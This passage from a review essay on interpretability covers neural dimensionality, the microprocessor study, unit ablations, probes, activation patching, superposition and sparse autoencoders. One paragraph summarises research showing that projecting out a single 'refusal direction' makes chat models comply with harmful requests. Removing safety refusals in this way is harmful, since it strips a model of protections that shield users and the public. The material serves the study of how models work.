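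Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) made this argument precise in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* by deriving an upper limit on the dimensionality of neural activity from its smoothness and the range of the task's variables. If recordings come close to the limit, their simplicity may reflect the task, and recording more neurons will not help.

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 2,800 natural images. When they ranked the dimensions of the activity by how much variation each explained, the nth explained roughly 1/n as much as the first. If that rule held exactly over 2,800 dimensions, the first ten would account for only about a third of the variation. Simpler images concentrated the variation in fewer dimensions,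 so an experimenter who had used only those images might have concluded that the visual cortex has a simple code.

### Face cells that match single factors

High dimensionality does not rule out neurons with understandable meanings. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared an artificial network with recordings from a part of the macaque cortex that responds to faces. The network compressed each picture of a face into a short list of numbers and rebuilt the picture from the list. Its training included a penalty that encouraged the numbers to vary independently, which researchers call disentangling. The researchers did not specify which properties the numbers should represent, but some of the numbers came to follow properties that people recognise, such as age and gender.

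Individual numbers corresponded to individual neurons, and the match was closer than for several alternatives, including a handcrafted model of faces and networks trained to classify them. The researchers also used signals from a handful of neurons to reconstruct faces the network had not seen. This is good evidence for the reductionist side, especially because the researchers did not choose the factors themselves.

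However, it covers a narrow range of stimuli. Portraits vary in fewer ways than natural scenes. Nastase and colleagues point out that face-selective areas that look uniform in tests with static pictures probably also encode movement and social information, which such pictures leave out. The match between factors and neurons is also a correlation, so it does not establish that the rest of the brain uses the neurons in this way.

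When single neurons are hard to interpret, combinations of neurons may be easier. Klindt and colleagues looked for directions in the activity of many neurons, much as interpretability researchers do in artificial networks. They scored each direction by the visual similarity of the images that activated it most, and found directions that scored higher than individual neurons. They report that their conclusions from artificial networks largely held in three sets of brain recordings. A population of neurons could therefore have understandable features even when single neurons have mixed selectivity.

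### Could the same methods explain a microprocessor?

These methods are hard to judge on brains because no one knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied them to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using registers to store numbers and other circuits to do arithmetic. These parts are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors that act as switches.

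An earlier team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 main transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record or alter any part. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated the first ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began with the equivalent of damaging single neurons in a brain. It forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first picture. For 1,560 of the transistors, this stopped all three games, and for another 186 it stopped exactly one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which aren't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who concluded from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors would be wrong.

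To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared the frequency of spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They examined five of these and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to the brightness of the next pixel.

They then used dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of many elements with a few underlying signals. They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 signals that they knew the chip used. Some of the six followed the clock that keeps the processor in step, and one followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. These signals are real and have functions in the chip, but identifying them does not explain how the processor carries out instructions,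 or how its gates form adders, which in turn form an arithmetic unit.

A method for tracing influence between regions had mixed success. It tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

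Jonas and Kording acknowledge that chips differ from brains in many ways, including that neurons have far more inputs than transistors, behave partly at random, and evolved rather than being designed. But they argue that several other differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is smaller and deterministic, has only one type of transistor, and lets experimenters manipulate every part. If the methods fail on the chip, Jonas and Kording see little reason to trust them more on brains.

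This answers the objection only in part. A general-purpose processor runs whatever program is in its memory, so nobody should expect any of its transistors to be dedicated to one game. Brains may be more specialised, in which case lesions would reveal more about them. Still, researchers need more evidence than a lesion effect or a tuning curve to establish what a part, such as a neuron, does.

The chip has understandable parts that the methods missed, so the study does not support the view that complicated systems lack such parts. It does not support using less experimental control either. Jonas and Kording describe the games as naturalistic behaviour, and they think the lesions would have been more informative if they had made the processor repeat a single operation. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

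### What naturalistic experiments gain and lose

Nastase and colleagues, the same three researchers who proposed direct fit, draw a different lesson from the failures of controlled experiments. They think neuroscientists should start from natural conditions instead of using them only to check a finished model. They draw on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained that experimenters sample people carefully to generalise to a population but do not sample situations in the same way. An experiment that separates variables that normally occur together may put the brain in a situation it has never faced.

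In a standard laboratory test of working memory, a person sees an item, waits, and decides whether a second item matches it. The task separates memory from perception and decision. When the same person reads a story, they have to combine each word with everything that came before, and the boundary between remembering and processing largely disappears. So a model of the laboratory task could be accurate and still explain little about reading.

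Nastase and colleagues want to keep controlled experiments, which they consider necessary for testing hypotheses. They also admit that in naturalistic designs the variables are correlated, rare events provide little data, and the results resemble those of observational research. If people smile more often when they speak, for example, it is hard to tell from a film of conversations whether a brain area responds to the smile or the voice. The researchers recommend stating each hypothesis as a model that predicts responses to new natural stimuli, then using manipulations to find where the model fails.

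In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) trained a network to predict brain scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 natural images. On average, it explained 30% of the variation in 83,071 small volumes of cortex. The researchers then identified the image features behind its predictions, such as the presence of a particular object.

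Grosbard and colleagues warn that correlations in natural images cannot fully separate genuine selectivity from accidents of the dataset. To get causal evidence, they edited images to add or remove a feature and found that the network's predicted brain response changed in the expected direction. The four participants never saw the edited images in a scanner, so the test shows what drives the network's predictions, and the claim about the brain depends on how well the network matches it.

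Researchers can control fairly realistic stimuli if they can generate them. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a computer model of faces with separate settings for three-dimensional shape and surface texture. Fourteen people judged how closely random faces resembled four colleagues they knew. The shape settings predicted their judgments, but the texture settings did not. The experiment measured behaviour, not neurons, and it was possible only because researchers already had a good model of how faces vary. They have no such model for most natural scenes, so they cannot yet be sure of changing one property of a realistic scene without changing others.

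## What do experimenter-chosen features reveal in artificial networks?

Researchers who study artificial networks avoid many of the obstacles that neuroscientists face. They can record every unit, repeat an input as often as they like and set any activation to an exact value. They have borrowed three kinds of experiment from neuroscience: measuring what single units respond to, training classifiers to read information from activations, and disabling parts to see what fails. In all three, the researcher usually decides beforehand which feature to look for.

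### Do selective units matter more?

A unit that responds mainly to one kind of input is the artificial counterpart of a sharply tuned neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether image classifiers depend more on such units than on others. They scored each unit with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

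Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

The researchers then fixed units at zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images grew. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a network that classified small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one. Removing units also did more harm to networks that had memorised shuffled labels than to networks that had learned from correct labels.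 Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any single unit, which fits a distributed code.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that average accuracy hides the effect. It reported that removing one unit often seriously damages accuracy on a few classes, and that a unit's selectivity predicts its importance to a particular class reasonably well. The two results are compatible because, if a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers its overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

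*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing units from a trained network also cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalized selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter during the first few passes through the training data. Selective units may therefore help a network learn without being essential once it is trained.

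The evidence from language models is similarly mixed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that respond differently to the different meanings of a word such as "match". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing the same number of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The changes were small in absolute terms in models of every size, but they were specific. In GPT-2, an early language model, removing the neurons for one meaning made the model worse at sentences that used that meaning and left sentences that used the other largely unaffected. So a selective neuron can be useful for influencing how a network treats one distinction, even when the network as a whole hardly depends on that neuron.

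### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Researchers can collect the inputs that activate a unit most and name what those inputs have in common, so they don't have to choose the classes themselves. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on the final layer of BERT, an influential language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that opened with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

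Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers looked at the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and agreed that the sentences shared a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in activation space, which have no expected meaning, also produced patterns 82% of the time.

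Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and they differ from one dataset to the next. Some patterns did hold more widely. In 27.0% of the neuron-word pairs tested on the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

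The study is old, but the problem extends beyond BERT. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, repeats the warning about narrow datasets and adds that some popular interpretability methods give plausible results even on networks with random weights. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it on other kinds of text and compared it with labels for random directions or an untrained network.

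### What a probe can read

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a chosen feature from a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. It does the same job as the linear classifier that Rigotti and colleagues applied to monkey neurons. For a feature that is either present or absent, a linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the feature is present. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. The weights define a direction in activation space, and w·h measures how far the activation vector extends along it.

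A probe can be accurate because the activations already separate the examples or because the probe has learned the task by itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and also gave probes a control task. In the control task, each word had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

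| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |

The probe with a hidden layer was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, and it was almost as accurate on the control task, where it had to memorise arbitrary labels. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The control also affected the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between its accuracy on the real and control tasks was wider on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0).

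Other researchers dispute what the gap measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags do not behave like language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the network had random weights. A control task therefore also measures how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, so it is a rough check on the probe rather than an exact correction.

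### Readable information that the network does not use

Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with this task. A probe could still read tense from one of these networks with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses.

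Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In a related experiment with random initial vectors, accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.40% (guessing would give 50%). The networks kept this information even though their task did not require it.

Conversely, a model can have information that its answers do not reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked language models matched pairs of questions, one about whether A causes B and one about whether B causes A. A probe could read the direction of causation from the activations, but the models' yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

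Probes can also combine information that a model uses with information that it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that detects true statements in a chat model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Removing the features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6%, and removing a random set changed it in 1%. The probe's weights alone were not enough to tell which features belonged to which set.

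### Can a linear probe reveal how a network is organised?

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that a successful linear probe does not establish that a network organises its inputs by the chosen feature, though researchers often treat it as evidence of this. A linear probe can work well even on an untrained network. A wide network with random weights computes many different functions, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth property of the input, much as a sum of waves can approximate a curve.

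Suppose we give a network pictures of a dot that can be anywhere in a square. Its activation vectors might form a flat sheet whose two directions correspond to the dot's coordinates. Or they might form a sheet that bends through hundreds of other dimensions, so that the coordinates explain only a small part of how the activations vary. A linear probe could recover the coordinates equally well from both. Kutluozen and colleagues call the flat case a linear world model and define it by h = Wz + μ + ε. The vector z contains the chosen factors, here the dot's coordinates, W is a fixed table of weights, and μ is a constant. The remainder ε has no linear relation to z and must be small.

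They propose three tests that a bent sheet should fail:

- Reverse prediction: predict the activations from the factors, instead of the factors from the activations. The result is low if the factors explain little of the variation in the activations.
- Spectral concentration: find the directions along which the activations vary most, and check whether these follow the factors.
- Transfer: fit a probe on one kind of picture and apply it to another kind with the same factors.

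In a simulation with two factors, the probe worked almost perfectly on untrained networks once they had about 100 hidden units. Reverse prediction, from the factors to the activations, distinguished between networks much better. With 1,024 hidden units, the factors explained about 20% of the variation in an untrained network's activations. They explained 78% in a network trained to report the factors, and 99% when the training also penalised large weights. The probe was equally accurate on both trained networks.

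Kutluozen and colleagues then studied DINOv3, a large image model trained on unlabeled pictures. They generated 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, controlling the positions of four people and two animals, and compared the model with a copy that had random weights.

| Test | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in positions that a probe explained | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Share of variation in activations that positions explained | 0.18 | 0.02 |
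| Probe's correlation with positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe's correlation with positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The 0.33 partly reflects how the researchers fitted the probe. Better tuning raised it to 0.66, which supports their argument that a probe needs an untrained network for comparison. The 0.18 should be judged against a maximum below 1, because twelve position coordinates could never explain all the variation in activations with hundreds of dimensions. In one of the two styles, the coordinates reached 35% of that maximum, against 5% for random weights. DINOv3 has clearly learned something about position that carries over between styles, but position is far from the main way it organises scenes. In larger versions of DINOv3, position was easier to read from the activations but explained less of their variation, presumably because these versions also represented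 more of everything else.

These tests set a higher standard than most claims about features require. A rarely active feature can explain very little of the variation in a network's activity and still determine its output when it is active. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse prediction and spectral concentration underrate rare features and features that lie along a curve. They also did not test how changing activations affects the output. They predict that steering along a direction that fails their tests will work on familiar inputs but less well on unfamiliar ones, which other researchers could check.

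### Swapping activations between two sentences

Researchers have to intervene on a network to learn whether it uses a feature. The simplest intervention is to set a unit to zero, but this may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. The result also depends on the value chosen, since Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero. Activation patching avoids an arbitrary choice by replacing activations with those from the network's run on a closely matched input.

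Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use pairs such as "the key", which should continue with "is", and "the keys", which should continue with "are". With this pair, activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the network on "the keys" and save every activation.
2. Run it on "the key" and calculate the margin, which is the score for "is" minus the score for "are".
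3. Run "the key" again, but replace one unit's activation with its saved value from "the keys".
4. Let the later layers continue from there and measure how far the margin falls.

If the unit helps carry the information that the subject is singular, the margin should shrink or change sign. Topic and tone cannot explain the change, because the two inputs share them. But comparing these inputs can reveal only the parts of the network that respond to the difference the experimenter put between them.

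Large models have hundreds of thousands of units, and testing each one takes a separate run. Han and colleagues therefore used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates a unit's effect as (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a. Here a and a′ are the unit's activations for the two inputs, and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the margin m changes with the activation. The estimate is accurate only if this rate stays roughly constant between a and a′, so Han and colleagues checked the results by actually swapping activations.

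The researchers applied the method to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they replaced the activations of the most important 0.1% of neurons while the model did other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. They had borrowed the four domains from neuroscience, but when they grouped the tasks by shared neurons alone, they got nearly the same four groups.

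This is good evidence that the models' neurons are specialised, though only on a coarse scale. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% across domains, so even related tasks relied mostly on different neurons. And even when we know that a neuron matters for social reasoning, we don't know what it contributes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked on a finer scale in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are".

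### When removing a part changes nothing

A large effect is easier to interpret than a small one, because a network can often do without a part that it normally uses. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost nothing. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word, which averaged 0.57, by an average of 0.42. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly the same.

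They also ran the reverse test, keeping the six neurons and four others that are important for a wide range of text, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The probability changed by only 0.08. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would have dismissed all six, although together they account for nearly all of these layers' contribution to the prediction.

Shilov and colleagues searched ten million passages for neurons that tend to matter together, rather than starting from a rule of grammar, and then worked out what the groups do. These groups leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. On new passages, they accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%.

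The six neurons seem to be redundant, all contributing at the same time. Later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later one often contributed more than usual. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes later layers helping a model recover from disturbances in early ones. So a part may have been doing the work even if removing it has no effect. Measuring how later layers change, or removing several parts together, can help show whether it was.

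### Chosen features that passed a causal test

The most convincing studies of chosen features start with a hypothesis specific enough to predict particular outputs. The researchers then change the feature inside the network, in varied contexts, and compare the results with those from a different change and from no change.

Chat models refuse some harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction largely controls this behaviour in each of 13 open models. They found it with the method Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment, subtracting the average activation vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, then replacing each activation vector h with h − (r·h)r removes the component along r and leaves the rest of h unchanged. With that component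 removed, the models mostly complied with harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the component hardly changed scores on most general tests, so it had not simply broken the models.

Two papers from 2025 complicate this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al.) finds several directions that can control refusal independently, so the original refusal direction is not unique. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al.) argues that a model's judgment that a request is harmful lies along a different direction from its tendency to refuse. A direction that controls refusal very well can therefore still be a poor guide to why the model refuses.

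The other example is a network that learned the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers trained the network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it a board. A probe with a hidden layer could read the contents of the squares from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe indicated a slightly different board, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that new board. The predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 when the researchers left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have been recalling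 games from its training.

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, found that the network uses many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board, so it may not calculate the board by the rules of Othello. The separate rules resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues reported for arithmetic, and many are simple enough for a person to understand.

How well linear probes could read the board depended on which feature the experimenters chose. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell whether each disc was black or white, and these got more than 20% of the squares wrong, which seemed to show that the network did not store the board as directions. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained a linear probe to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it was almost perfect. They could also edit the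 network's representation of the board by adding a direction to the activations.

A disc's colour depends on its owner and on whose turn it is, just as the neuron in the earlier example depended on a light and a tone, so a linear probe cannot get the colour by adding the two. The Othello network had a simple feature, but the first experimenters chose a different one. Othello has so few plausible alternatives that someone soon tried the right one, but nobody has a comparable list of alternatives for most of what a language model does.

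## How are features extracted without choosing them in advance, and what turns up?

Othello has so few plausible features that researchers found the right one by trying alternatives. A language model has too many to try this way, so researchers need a method that can identify features without a list of candidates. Single units are unlikely to work as features because many respond to several unrelated things. The main methods start from the superposition hypothesis, which is one explanation of this mixing, and try to separate what is mixed.

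### Two ways to get a mixed unit

Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features by directions at right angles. If each direction lies along an axis, each unit responds to one feature. If we turn both directions by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. The layer still holds the same information, and turning the axes by the same angle separates the features again. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in their survey of the theory and methods, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to warn that finding units that respond to several features is not enough to establish superposition.

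In superposition, the layer has more features than dimensions, so no choice of axes can give every feature its own axis. An example with three features in two dimensions shows how this can work.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three arrows of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two, can represent three features. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' arrows. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is cos 120° = −0.5.

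| Active features | Readouts | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the overlaps produce negative readings for the other two, which should read zero. Replacing negatives with zero, as many artificial units already do, recovers the right answer exactly. If two features are active, the method picks out the right two but halves their strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as when none is active, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

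The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in about 0.03% of inputs. A layer that used its two dimensions for only two of the features would miss the third in the 1% of inputs where it is present. But if each feature were present half the time, two or more would coincide in half of all inputs, and sharing dimensions would have no advantage. Language seems to suit the scheme, because any passage mentions only a tiny fraction of the things a text could mention.

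Small networks do learn such arrangements. Shi and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to squeeze features through a narrow layer. The networks represented some features in their own dimensions, left out others, and arranged the rest in triangles, pentagons or pairs of opposite arrows. The outcome depended on how rare and important the features were.

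Superposition also means that a low score from a linear probe does not prove that a feature is missing. Suppose two on-off features are independent and equally common, and point in opposite directions. A linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in either one, however rare they are, while a readout that sets negative values to zero becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer.

### How many features can a layer store?

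Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims in the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the second is that a linear readout can recover each feature's strength from that vector. Let d be the number of dimensions, m the number of features and k the largest number of features that can be active at once.

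If only the first part has to hold, d can be as small as about k log(m/k), according to a classical result. But reading out the features then requires solving an optimisation problem for every input. For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

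The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. Let ε be the largest error we will accept. If the overlap between any two directions is below ε/k, then k active features together change any readout by less than k × ε/k = ε. The number of directions that can meet this condition grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, so doubling d roughly squares the number of features.

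For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.5, just small enough to tell a present feature from an absent one, the formula in the proof guarantees room for about two trillion features if three are active at a time. If five are active, it guarantees room for about 28,000, and if ten are, only 4,096, which ordinary perpendicular directions would provide anyway. These figures are conservative because they cover every possible combination of features. A network could store more if occasional errors are acceptable, since overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel.

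Garg and colleagues also prove that, for on-off features, adding a constant and an activation function to the readout does not change how capacity grows. A language model could therefore represent an enormous number of features through superposition, but a theorem about capacity does not show that trained models do so.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does store features this way, researchers have to find the directions from the activations alone. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Barez and colleagues trace it to sparse coding, a line of research that includes 1996 work by the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field.

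An SAE is a small separate network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list z of latent activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from the list:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

U and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of U is the readout direction for one latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that latent contributes when active. If we give an SAE three latents, set the constants to zero and use the three arrows from the triangle for both U and D, the encoder computes exactly the last column of the table above.

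A latent's two directions can differ. Garg and colleagues point out that this has caused confusion about which one is the "true" feature. Their analysis implies that a feature can have both, as long as its readout direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions that other features contribute.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total latent activation, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct the activations perfectly in countless meaningless ways. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

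The penalty also makes latent activations too small. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and a latent's direction matches it exactly. If z is the latent's activation, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. A variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest latent activations, say 50, with the rest set to zero. It therefore uses as many latents for a simple input as for a complicated one, so a later variant fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs.

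An SAE's designers don't choose which features it learns, but they choose how many latents it has and roughly how many can be active at once. They also assume that features are directions that add up. An SAE will return latents whether or not the network's own features have this form.

### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE supplies numbered latents without meanings. Since there can be millions of them, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the standard procedure:

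1. Collect passages in which the latent is active, typically including those in which it is strongest.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give a language model only this description and ask it to predict the latent's activation on other passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the label's score.

The third step improves on reading only the strongest examples, which misled researchers about BERT's neuron 221, because it tests the label on passages its author did not see. But the score measures only how well the label describes the inputs that activate a latent, not what the latent does to the output. In Anthropic's study of a large model, the strength of a latent's activation predicted the effect of removing it much less accurately than an estimate based on the latent's link to the output. Labels can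 also score well for dictionaries whose directions are largely random.

Rare exceptions also barely change most scores. Suppose a latent responds to any word containing "coff", and the test passages mention coffee 99 times for every coffin. The label "references to coffee" will then account for 99% of the activations and get an excellent score.

### What turned up as dictionaries grew

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied SAEs to a small language model. They reported interpretable latents that were "effectively invisible" in its individual neurons, and found that changing these latents altered the text the model generated. They warned that some latents might not have a single meaning, especially when weakly active.

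*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) tested the method on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to errors in code, excessive praise and awareness of gender bias. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and in pictures as well as text. When the researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its normal maximum and asked for the best way to get to a nearby shop, the model answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk".

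These latents are good evidence that the method finds more than individual words, because a latent that responds to a bridge's name in several languages and to its photograph cannot be tracking a string of letters. But the researchers chose which latents to display, and only about 12 million of the 34 million were ever active in a large sample of text. Templeton and colleagues still thought their set was orders of magnitude short of complete, although Ronge and colleagues note that nobody has said what a complete set would be.

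Also in 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In very wide dictionaries, up to 90% of latents could "die", meaning they stop activating and so stop learning. The team's training method reduced this to 7%, which makes better use of the dictionary, though an active latent is not necessarily a feature.

More recent projects have applied the method to more models and layers. Google's *Gemma Scope*, released in 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues report that training them took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. *Gemma Scope* cautions that 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features, because many probably overlap. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues trained a related tool with 10 million latents that covers all 18 layers of a model at once. *Qwen-Scope*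 (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. For one model with 27 billion parameters and 64 layers, it has about 80,000 latents per layer, or roughly 5 million in all.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar results from different families of models suggest a general fact about how language models organise information. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because all these projects used the same kind of tool. That tool imposes the same form on whatever it analyses, so it may have produced some of the similarity.

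A dictionary of millions of latents is far larger than the handful of features in the reductionist programme, but any one activation vector needs far fewer latents. *Qwen-Scope* uses either 50 or 100 at a time. A patient person could read through that many, but would learn something only if the labels were right.

### The coffee latent and the coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested this by trying to reproduce Anthropic's findings with public tools. They used Llama-3.1-8B and public SAEs with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had already labelled the latents.

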